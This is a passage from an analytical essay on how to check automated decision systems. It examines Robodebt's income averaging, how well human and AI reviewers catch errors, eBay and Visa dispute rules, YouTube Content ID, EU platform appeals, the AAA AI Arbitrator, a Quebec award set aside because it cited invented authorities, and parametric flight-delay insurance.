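5. If no adequate explanation arrived, it demanded the "overpayment". Suppose claimants could earn $100 a fortnight freely and lost 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The student would get a bill for $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all, while owing nothing.

The tax office's total was correct, and anyone could have repeated the arithmetic, but the scheme wrongly assumed that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed data that a separate department, Social Services, gave to the later royal commission into the scheme. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports his finding that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings.

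For years, the Department of Human Services had used mismatches between tax and benefit records only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the claimant and, if necessary, the employer. According to the commission's overview, quoted at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the automated system sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. The burden of proof moved to claimants, who might have to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Those who did not respond were given a debt, so the department could have predicted that most people would be billed by averaging. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those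 who had gone through the online system.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy (2021) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a first settlement of the victims' class action.

Replay would not have caught this mistake, because the same yearly total always gives the same average. An audit that compared the debts with the department's own rules would have missed it too, and something close to this happened. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined those rules and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The detection rate in the formula was zero for this mistake, so checking more cases would not have helped. The National Anti-Corruption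 Commission found in 2026 that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation about the scheme's legality, though it concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

On appeal, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

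Two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that such data was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. The department's own lawyers had warned about the same problem in 2014.

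The scheme failed partly through problems of honesty and law, which no sampling plan would have fixed. But the case also shows that finding an error and stopping it are separate jobs, because the tribunal members could find errors but had no power over the program. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems.

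The losses also went far beyond the debts. The government collected an average of about $2,000 from each person who paid, which an official might see as bounded stakes. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts, but refunds could not reverse all the harm. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement he approved in June 2026 allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric injury, 25 times the average amount collected, as well as funeral expenses and compensation for some bereaved relatives. Individually assessed payments may continue until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

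In 2021, Murphy had seen little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and the settlement he approved was worth about $112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They supported a new claim that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent, and the second settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.7 billion the wider package of measures was supposed to save.

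### How good are human checkers?

All of the formulas depend on s, which few organisations measure. Evidence suggests it is often well below 1, even for experts.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. If the retailer's auditor caught 30% of errors (s = 0.3), a clean sample of 3,000 would allow for up to 3,300 wrong refunds a year instead of 1,000. People do little better when checking human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of its ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and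 short training packages helped only modestly.

Refunds should be easier to check than medical messages or research papers, but experts miss simple factual errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an American case in which a lawyer filed a document referring to court decisions that did not exist. Anyone could have looked the decisions up, but the trial judge relied on them, and the mistake came out only on appeal.

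Detection also depends on effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company accounts, seeing one line of the accounts per lookup. The reviewer caught none of the seeded errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The test used a single model and only 25 defective drafts at each setting, and it is not direct evidence about people, but the trade-off between checking time and missed errors applies to any checker. The experimenters counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups therefore take 27 minutes, so checking every draft this way saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

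A refund program with an error rate of 0.1% is far from that threshold. An auditor who considers each case separately will therefore reasonably skim, because each one is almost certainly fine. Careful checks are valuable for what they show about the other 997,000 decisions. The retailer has to deliberately pay auditors to be thorough and judge them by something other than how many cases they clear.

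Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve an agent's requests all day stop reading them. They tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming their own view. They also adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. This position paper draws on decades of automation research, but some of its evidence on AI agents is early or self-reported by users.

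They mainly criticize live supervision, where a person follows an agent and approves its steps. Auditing a sample avoids some of the problems, since the auditor works at their own pace and can look at whole cases, but boredom is still a problem. In a sample of 3,000 with an error rate of 0.1%, about three decisions will be wrong, and an auditor may go for months without seeing one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, rotating staff and keeping up their practical skills. For refunds, the auditor could decide each claim before seeing what the program did, which would also keep clerks in practice.

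Planting known mistakes among the sampled cases would help with the boredom and also measure s. If the retailer plants 40 wrong decisions and the auditor catches 20, s is about 0.5 for mistakes of that kind, but it may be much lower for others. An auditor might catch every refund over the limit and still miss every false "lost" scan, because the only evidence on the screen is the scan. To catch those, the auditor needs another source, such as a call to the depot.

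### Whether AI should check AI

An AI checker can look at every decision, so f rises from 0.003 to 1. Even if it recognises only half of the mistakes, it will catch a new fault after about two wrong decisions on average, compared with 333 for a perfect human checking the sample. Boredom doesn't reduce its accuracy either. A retailer that refused to use an AI checker would leave many ordinary mistakes in place.

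AI checkers vary widely in how many errors they catch, though. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into real papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The best system found about 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, while two openly available models tuned to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% in either field. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, and almost every system did better on blatant ones, so a test that plants only blatant errors will overestimate s.

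Using several checkers helps if they miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. This is good evidence that a second AI can catch errors the first one misses, but weaker evidence about refunds, because Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter a lot when errors are rare. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of a million good decisions, somebody has to read 10,000 false alarms to find a few hundred real mistakes.

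The main objection is that an AI checker may share the decider's blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two independent votes because the judges shared errors. If each checker independently caught half of all mistakes, nine checkers would all miss a given mistake about once in 500 times, while two would both miss it one time in four.

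AI checkers seem to be particularly bad at noticing missing information. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, created by deleting something from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes and tried five kinds of remedy, including more votes and better prompts. None made the judges good enough to use on single notes. The physicians in the Biro experiment missed many omissions, but no more often than other errors. This weakness matters for any decision that relies on records, because the evidence that would overturn the decision may be missing, as the fortnightly payslips were in Robodebt.

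Human checkers make mistakes too. When an AI agent and a human separately audited 340 statistical claims, they agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes. The two kinds of checker are more useful together. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the American food assistance programme. With AI review alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target at the lower of the detection rates tested, and 21 reached it when the AI caught every error it was able to detect. Adding ordinary human review to the weaker AI raised the number to 25, because human reviewers could find errors in cases that the AI had not flagged.

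The retailer should therefore draw its sample for human review from all decisions, including those the AI checker has approved. If people review only the decisions the checker flags, they will never see the mistakes it misses, and the audit will give no upper limit on how many there are.

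## Online dispute resolution

Online marketplaces have used software to settle small disputes for more than twenty years, and eBay's system is the best-known example. *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), by Colin Rule, who ran the system at the time, reports that eBay handled more than 60 million disputes a year and that software resolved 90% of them without human help. Most disputes were about modest sums, typically $70 to $100, according to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014).

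eBay could automate so much because most of each sale took place on its own systems. It had the listing, the winning bid and the messages between buyer and seller, and from 2002 it also owned PayPal, which processed many of the payments. Buyers could claim under its money-back guarantee only if they had used one of five approved payment methods, which helped to keep out cases with no record of payment.

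The part of eBay's system closest to the proposal dealt with winning bidders who didn't pay. When a seller reported one, the software messaged the buyer, who could pay, show that they had already paid, or ask to cancel. If the buyer ignored the message or the seller was still unhappy, the seller could put a strike on the buyer's account, and eBay suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. Del Duca and colleagues say this process handled tens of millions of disputes a year with no human involvement unless a buyer appealed.

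The software granted every buyer's first appeal automatically, and staff read only second and later appeals. Tens of millions of disputes therefore needed only tens of thousands of human decisions, about one for every thousand disputes. A buyer could remove an undeserved strike just by appealing, and forgiving a guilty buyer cost little, because a seller who hadn't yet shipped the goods lost only eBay's fee of 1% or 2% of the price. Since every first appeal succeeded, the success rate of first appeals doesn't indicate how many strikes were wrong.

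Buyers' complaints that an item never came or didn't match the listing were harder to resolve. The software asked some questions and put the buyer in touch with the seller. If they hadn't settled the matter after three business days, the buyer could escalate it to eBay's staff, who decided the case.

The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy. Rule's presentation also notes that the parties resolved most cases amicably, and in many of those the software may have done little more than pass messages between them. People settle for many reasons. A seller who is sure that a vase was intact when shipped may still refund $75 to avoid a bad review, particularly since eBay let buyers leave negative ratings for sellers but not the reverse. Such a settlement doesn't establish whether the vase was broken, so there is no decision to check for accuracy.

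eBay also limited refunds to the purchase price and original postage. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's home and burns the family. The buyer could get back the price of the phone from eBay, but would have to go to court for the rest. The limit made eBay's decisions cheap to get wrong without making the phone any safer.

### A card dispute decided from records alone

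The card network Visa has a rule that decides some disputes even when the two sides disagree. It applies when a cardholder tells their bank (the issuer) that they never made an online purchase. A thief may have made the purchase, or the cardholder may have forgotten it or be lying. Since 15 April 2023, a shop has been able to defeat such a claim with what Visa calls Compelling Evidence 3.0. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) gives the conditions.

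1. The shop provides a description of the item.
2. The same card paid for two earlier purchases at the same shop, between 120 and 365 days before the dispute, and nobody reported either as fraud.
3. At least two of four details match across the purchases: the customer's login, the delivery address, the device and the IP address, which identifies an internet connection.
4. At least one of the matching details is the device or the IP address.

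If the shop meets all four conditions, the issuer becomes liable for the payment. Visa doesn't explain the 120-day minimum, but it presumably gives cardholders time to notice and report any earlier fraud. The fourth condition makes sense because a thief with a stolen password can match the login and the delivery address from anywhere.

The *CE3.0 Overview* from Verifi, the Visa subsidiary that collects the data, describes two ways to use the rule. In the first, the issuer is about to file a dispute. Visa picks two to five earlier purchases, the shop's computer returns the details immediately, and Visa blocks the dispute if they match. In the second, the issuer has already filed the dispute, and the shop picks two earlier purchases itself and sends the evidence through its bank. The issuer can refuse liability, but it risks paying the costs if the shop's bank takes the case to arbitration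 and wins.

The first way produces better evidence because the shop can't choose which purchases to show. But the shop still supplies the details and gains if they match. Verifi lets shops decide how to identify a device, and the conditions don't require the shop to prove that it hasn't altered its records since the sale.

Suppose Maria buys games from an online shop in January and April, using her tablet and her usual login. On 1 October she reports a $60 charge from August as fraud because she doesn't recognise it. In fact she bought a game and forgot about it. All three purchases used the same login and tablet, so Visa correctly blocks the dispute.

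Now suppose Maria's nephew stayed with her in August and used the tablet to buy the game without asking. Every field in the shop's records is the same as before, so Visa blocks this dispute too, although Maria is telling the truth. Visa says it aims to identify purchases in which the "cardholder (or authorized person)" took part. Blocking the dispute would be right if Maria had let her nephew buy games, but the records show which tablet was used, not whether he had permission. An auditor who saw only those records would approve both decisions, so auditing a sample of decisions would not expose the mistake unless somebody phoned Maria.

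The rule may still be good policy even if the records don't show who bought the game. Somebody has to lose the $60, and Maria can put a passcode on her tablet more easily than the shop can find out who is holding it. This justifies the rule as a sensible way to share out losses without establishing who made the purchase, though that distinction may mean little to a customer whose bank has just rejected her fraud report.

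The outcome for Maria depends on her bank. Verifi notes that an issuer may write off the loss, or take back the temporary refund and reject the customer's claim. Maria could still file a different kind of dispute, such as one claiming that the goods never came, but that claim would be false.

The rule sensibly leaves disputes over a cardholder's first purchase from a merchant to the ordinary process, because the records can't meet the second condition. However, the published conditions include no maximum price, so a $6,000 purchase gets the same treatment as a $60 one. Visa's rule thus meets the proposal's requirement for digital records but not its requirement for bounded stakes. Neither Visa's document nor Verifi's gives an error rate.

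### When the whole case is online

Digital evidence should be most likely to lead to correct decisions on video and social media platforms, because the disputed content is itself a file. The platform has that file, its own rules and a record of what it did.

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of that year's claims and that over 65% of the disputes ended in their favour. These figures do not show whether the system is almost always right or usually wrong.

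The 65% depends on decisions by copyright owners. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the owner reviews the dispute and has 30 days to drop the claim or insist on it. If the owner doesn't reply, the claim expires. Google's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 attributes uploaders' wins to owners who gave up the claim or missed the deadline. These statistics therefore count a valid claim as a loss for the owner if the owner misses the deadline, and an invalid claim as a win if the owner insists on it.

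The low dispute rate is no easier to interpret. Take 100,000 automated claims. At the 2024 rate for such claims, 0.54%, uploaders would dispute 540, and at 65% they would win 351. Suppose that all 351 claims were mistakes. The overall error rate still depends on the 99,460 claims that nobody disputed:

| Share of undisputed claims that are wrong | Total mistakes | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
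| 0% | 351 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,346 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10,297 | 10.3% |

YouTube's published figures are consistent with all three rows. Someone whose holiday video earns nothing has little reason to dispute a copyright claim on its soundtrack, even if the claim is wrong. Disputing is also risky, because the copyright owner can respond with a formal request to remove the video.

Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims people made manually, about twice the rate for automated claims. The software may make fewer mistakes than people do, but people may also be handling harder cases, such as clips the software can't match.

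Software is very good at detecting that a video contains a particular song. But a match doesn't show whether the uploader bought a licence, or whether the law allows a reviewer to play ten seconds of the chorus, and those questions often decide whether a copyright claim is justified.

The European Union's Digital Services Act provides a second test because it lets users challenge platforms' decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. They can complain to the platform or go to an outside body. In the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, the legal researcher Paddy Leerssen explains that national regulators accredit these outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms.

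*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies report much higher reversal rates. Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions in its first 1,500 rulings, according to Tech Policy Press's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

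| Figure | Whose cases it covers | Who decides | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID disputes, 2024 | Uploaders who disputed a copyright owner's claim (fewer than 1% of claims) | The copyright owner, sometimes by not replying | Over 65% |
| Complaints to platforms in the EU | Users who complained | The platform | About 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, first 1,500 rulings | Users who went to an outside body and whose cases it could accept and decide | An independent reviewer | Over 75% |

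The last two rows don't show that platforms miss most of their own errors, because people who take a case to a second body are probably more convinced they are right, and the body then discards many of the cases it gets. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that Appeals Centre Europe had received nearly 10,000 disputes by August 2025, of which about 3,300 were within its scope and about 1,500 had led to a decision.

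The cases that reach outside bodies are also a tiny fraction of users' complaints to platforms. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* counts just over 1,800 such cases in the first half of 2025. If complaints arrived evenly over the two years, that is about one outside case for every 23,000 complaints. Pooling the bodies' results wouldn't help much either. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) reports that the bodies began work at different times and report on different periods. Hungary's body takes cases only in Hungarian, and another doesn't publish how many final decisions it makes.

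Still, the reversals are evidence that complete records don't prevent mistakes. Platforms reversed their own decisions nearly 50 million times, each time admitting something against their interest. Some may have given way just to keep a user happy, but it would be surprising if most did. Appeals Centre Europe also found mistakes in some areas where the facts might seem simple. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services in the year to March 2026.

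The bigger problem for the proposal is that reviewers often can't get the evidence. YouTube gave Appeals Centre Europe no content during its first months, so it could rule on only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. In the following period, platforms could not or would not supply the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts. As with the audit store in the Horizon case, a complete digital record existed, but outsiders often couldn't get it.

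To learn the error rate, a regulator would need an audit sample of all moderation decisions, and none of these figures comes from one.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

An arbitrator decides a whole case in place of a court, whereas a moderation decision usually concerns a single post. The losing side in arbitration usually can't appeal. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which now takes commercial disputes as well as construction ones, drafts arbitration decisions for a human to review (*AI Led Arbitration Rules*, 2026; *AI Arbitrator* web page).

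1. The claimant files the case online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and a case that has to go to the association under the parties' contract moves to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties take turns to submit written arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, normally with ten business days for each turn. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
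3. The AI summarises each party's submissions, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries. It also produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline, for them to review.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects that the arbitrator is biased or not diligent, the association removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints another.
5. The AI analyses the key issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
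6. The AI drafts an award, meaning the decision, with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any of it, and then signs it.
7. The parties receive the signed award, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for their comments. They then have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typing or calculation errors.

The parties see some of the AI's work but not the parts where it reaches a conclusion:

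| AI output | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the submissions | See and comment | Sees |
| Account of the case and timeline | See and comment | Sees |
| Analysis of the key issues | Never see | Sees and can change |
| Draft award | Never see | Sees and can change |

Suppose a plasterer claims $40,000 from a builder for work on a block of flats. The builder replies that half the ceilings cracked and that it had to pay another firm to replace them. The plasterer sends invoices, photos and a letter blaming a leaking roof. The builder sends its own photos and a letter in which the site manager says the roof was sound.

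If the AI's summary leaves out the leak, the plasterer can point that out. But if the AI then decides that the site manager's letter is more convincing, only the arbitrator will see its reasoning in time to change it. The plasterer will first read that reasoning in the final award, when the association's rules no longer allow anyone to correct it. The AI's draft may also have reached the opposite conclusion without the plasterer ever knowing.

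There are good reasons to keep the draft private. Parties don't see drafts in ordinary arbitration, and showing them one here would invite another round of argument. A losing party might also attack every change the arbitrator made. But the association could keep each draft private and still publish how often arbitrators change the result. A very low rate could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators aren't reading them closely. Planting errors in some practice drafts, as the retailer did with its refunds, would help to tell which.

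The fixed fee covers both the association's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If, hypothetically, $1,500 of it went to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour, the arbitrator would be working at a discount after 3.75 hours. Under any fixed fee, an arbitrator who accepts a plausible draft earns more per hour than one who reads every exhibit.

The association's system also relies on much weaker evidence than Visa's does. Everything in the plasterer's case is a digital document that one side chose and submitted. The result depends on whether to believe the site manager, whom nobody can question because there are no live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that taking only documents-only cases eliminates those that depend on witness testimony or credibility, but this is true only when the parties recognise that they need a witness. The parties could submit machine-native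 evidence, such as readings from a moisture sensor, but the rules don't require any.

The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator also has no firm limit on stakes. Akin's *AI Arbitrator Launched by the AAA-ICDR* (February 2026) described a tool for low-value cases, with plans for larger ones, but the association's rules from the same month set no maximum. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), the association said the system was not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. That limit is useful, but a case that looks simple when filed can turn out to involve a more complex dispute, such as one over a leaking roof.

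The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. Its October 2025 answers gave almost the same figures, which came from testing before the launch. Neither page gives the number of cases behind the figures. The savings are plausible, since reading and summarising documents takes up much of an arbitrator's time, and they could let people pursue claims that would otherwise be too expensive. But the figures don't measure whether the awards are correct.

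### Whether a court will uphold the award

If the loser won't pay, the winner needs a court to enforce the award. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes "by arbitration". Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, argues that the act doesn't cover decisions by AI alone, because its text, structure and history show that arbitration meant a decision by a person in 1925. On this reading, federal law doesn't require courts to enforce an agreement to let AI decide a dispute. State law would apply instead, so each state could choose whether to allow such agreements.

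Horton prefers that result to a national ban or automatic enforcement because it would let states experiment. The argument depends on how much weight a court gives to what "arbitration" meant in 1925. A court could decide instead that a process is arbitration if the parties agreed to accept a neutral outsider's decision, and that Congress had no reason to think about machines either way.

The American Arbitration Association's system largely avoids the problem because a person signs every award. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, an article from June 2026, the association describes the human role as "central" and makes the arbitrator responsible for the final award. Its rules are a little less reassuring, because parties who choose the process consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. If an arbitrator signed a draft after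 reading it for a few minutes, the losing party could quote the words "preliminary decision" and argue that the AI had really decided the case.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court dealt with a human arbitrator who had relied too heavily on AI. A care home operator had sought about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period when its beds were available but the body had paid it nothing. Their agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the notice came almost three years after the body's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

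The award's own legal reasoning relied on five authorities that did not exist: an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. When the parties looked up the reference numbers of the court decisions, they found unrelated cases. The health body argued that the court should not infer the use of AI without expert evidence, but the judge needed only to find that AI use was more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result, and he set the award aside on 22 April 2026.

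The judge considered whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties agreed to, not whether the claim was late. Quebec courts can't reopen the merits of an arbitration, so even an award with poor legal reasoning normally stands. But the parties had chosen the arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. The judge added that writing out the reasons matters because people often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who lets a machine write the reasons loses that chance to catch a mistake.

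The judge accepted that arbitrators may use research assistants and reliable AI tools, and he left open the possibility that an award could stand if the AI's part was small or the mistake didn't matter much. In this case the invented authorities were the core of the reasoning, so a party could reasonably think that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. It also notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles rules in the main international treaty on arbitration and in the model law that many countries have adopted, so courts elsewhere may take an interest.

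The case suggests that a human signature is not enough. The Quebec arbitrator heard the parties in person for half a day, yet his award rested on invented authorities that he evidently hadn't looked up. The parties caught the problem because invented citations are easy to check. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI if the citations were real. An arbitrator who adopts a fluent, correctly sourced draft without thinking about it leaves much less evidence. As AI systems make fewer crude mistakes, courts may find this kind of delegation harder to detect even if it becomes more common.

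The remedy was also slow and expensive. The care home's operator needed lawyers and a two-day hearing, waited more than eight months after the award for a judgment, and then had to start again with a new arbitrator. That was worth doing for C$1.2 million, but hardly anyone would do it for the small claims the proposal is meant to cover.

Supporters of AI arbitration can reply that the problem in Quebec was a lack of consent. The parties had asked for a human decision and didn't get one. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* argues that parties may choose to entrust some or all of the decision to AI to save time or money, and cites the American Arbitration Association's platform as an example of a different model they can agree to. It adds that parties who do this will have very little room to challenge the award later.

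Consent is a strong reply to the legal objection, but it makes the oversight problem worse. The Quebec parties could get the award set aside because the arbitrator hadn't done what they agreed to. If they had agreed to an AI decision, relying on AI would have been part of the procedure. Consent makes the process fairer to people who understand what they are choosing, but it also removes one of the few ways to challenge a bad award. Nor does it fully answer Horton, because two parties can't turn something into arbitration under a federal statute simply by calling it that.

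The value of consent also depends on who gives it. A builder and a plasterer who both choose the AI process after falling out have made a real choice, and the association's rules let either of them refuse. Horton is more worried about the standard contracts that consumers and employees accept without negotiating. One study he cites found arbitration clauses in the consumer contracts of 81 of America's 100 largest companies. If companies wrote an AI decider into those clauses, customers would be treated as consenting to it when they opened an account.

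### Tribunals without a human

Some people want to remove the human arbitrator. The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol would use panels of AI arbitrators, as in the Portland hotel case. Horton describes a 2019 lending dispute in Hangzhou, China, in which an AI system called Xiaozhi questioned the parties, analysed their evidence and issued a ruling in thirty minutes.

Technology is no longer the main obstacle. The American Arbitration Association already sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision to help it plan its case or negotiate a settlement. The result is not binding, and the association distinguishes the simulator from its AI Arbitrator. But two parties could agree in a contract to accept a simulated decision as final. The main questions would then be whether a court would enforce the contract and whether anyone could check the decision.

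Horton expects companies to try AI arbitrators first in debt collection and in disputes about whether workers are employees or contractors. They have financial reasons to do so. An AI doesn't need a hearing room or days to deliberate, and it could handle "mass arbitration", a tactic in which lawyers file thousands of separate claims at once and the company has to pay an arbitrator's fee for each. Arbitration is also private and often produces no written reasons, so an AI that can't explain its decisions would depart less from normal practice there than in court.

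In debt collection, the sums are often small and the accounts are digital, as the proposal requires. But the creditor keeps those accounts, and benefits from an entry showing that a customer owes $1,800. The customer may reply that she paid the debt's previous owner, or that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and the creditor's records may not show either fact. A tribunal could require proof of payment history from an independent bank and send every case with a serious reply to a person, though this would reduce the savings.

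Disputes about employment status are much less suitable for autonomous AI decisions. A delivery company may have a perfect log of every shift, route and payment, but whether its drivers are employees depends on how much control the company has over them and how much control legally makes a worker an employee. If one AI decided 5,000 drivers' claims, it would probably interpret the law the same way each time. Each claim might be small, but a single misreading would decide all of them, as in the Polymarket vote on Zelensky's suit.

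eBay's unpaid-item process was also a tribunal without a human, and it worked on easier material. A payment had either arrived or it hadn't, and a buyer who objected to a first strike got it removed without having to prove anything. An AI arbitrator can't be that generous with a debt or a wage claim, because cancelling its decision for one side takes money from the other.

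## Automated claims processing

Good records matter even more in insurance claims than in arbitration, because the insurer that pays a claim usually also decides it, whereas an arbitrator is an outsider. Some kinds of insurance have much better records than others. For a flight-delay claim, the insurer can get the deciding fact directly from an air traffic database. A claim for a stolen suitcase relies partly on the insurer's own records and partly on the customer's word. A claim for another week in a rehabilitation clinic depends mostly on a judgement about the patient, which no system logs.

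### Policies that pay on a measurement

Parametric insurance pays when a measured index, such as rainfall or minutes of delay, reaches a level called the trigger. In the simplest version,

payout = L if X ≥ T, and otherwise 0

where X is the measurement, T is the trigger and L is a sum fixed in the policy. Some policies pay in proportion instead. Between the trigger and an upper level M, they pay

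payout = L × (X − T) / (M − T)

and above M they pay the full L. With a trigger of two hours, an upper level of six hours and a maximum of €300, a four-hour delay would pay €150.

Neither formula includes what the customer actually lost. The gap between the payout and the loss is called basis risk.

The French insurer AXA sold a product of this kind, Fizzy, from September 2017, at first for flights between Paris and the United States. Ledger Insights' *AXA withdraws blockchain flight delay compensation experiment* explains that if a flight was at least two hours late, a preset sum went to the customer's bank account without any claim. Suppose a similar policy pays €150 and three passengers buy it:

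| Passenger | Delay | Actual loss | Payout | Loss left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana misses the last train and pays for a hotel | 1 h 50 min | €240 | €0 | €240 |
| Ben has no plans that evening | 3 h | €0 | €150 | None (€150 gain) |
| Chloe misses the start of a cruise | 3 h | €2,000 | €150 | €1,850 |

The record is perfect in all three cases, and an auditor would approve every decision. Ana has no grounds for an appeal because her flight's delay was ten minutes short of the trigger.

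This type of insurance fits the proposal very well because the evidence comes from a third party, a check costs almost nothing, and the payout is fixed. But it achieves this by deciding claims on the length of the delay instead of the passenger's loss, which is harder to assess. That is fair to people who understand it, but Ana may have thought she was insuring against missing her train. AXA told the Law Gazette that it had "delegated the compensation decision to an independent network". But AXA had already made the important decision by setting the trigger at two hours, and the network only applied that rule.

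A fixed payout also doesn't limit the insurer's total losses, since a storm over Paris or a wrong timestamp in the database would trigger hundreds of policies at once.

Few people have measured basis risk. *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016) measures it for a livestock policy in northern Kenya, where payouts depend on an index for a whole area and not on how many animals each household loses. In household data from eight half-year seasons, the policy reduced exposure to severe losses shared across an area, such as those from a drought, by an average of 63%. However, many severe losses hit one household and spared its neighbours, so policyholders kept an average of 69% of their original risk from severe losses. This is one product in one region, and flight insurance could do better or worse. But drought was supposed to be the main danger to these herders,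 so the index should have suited them.

AXA eventually withdrew Fizzy, telling Artificial Lawyer that the product had missed its commercial targets and that demand was too low (*AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech*, 2020). Insurance Post's *Axa stops selling blockchain flight delay product* adds that AXA lacked good ways to sell it. None of these reasons suggests that Fizzy paid the wrong people, but the decisions that are easiest to check may not be the ones customers most want help with.

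### Simple property and travel claims

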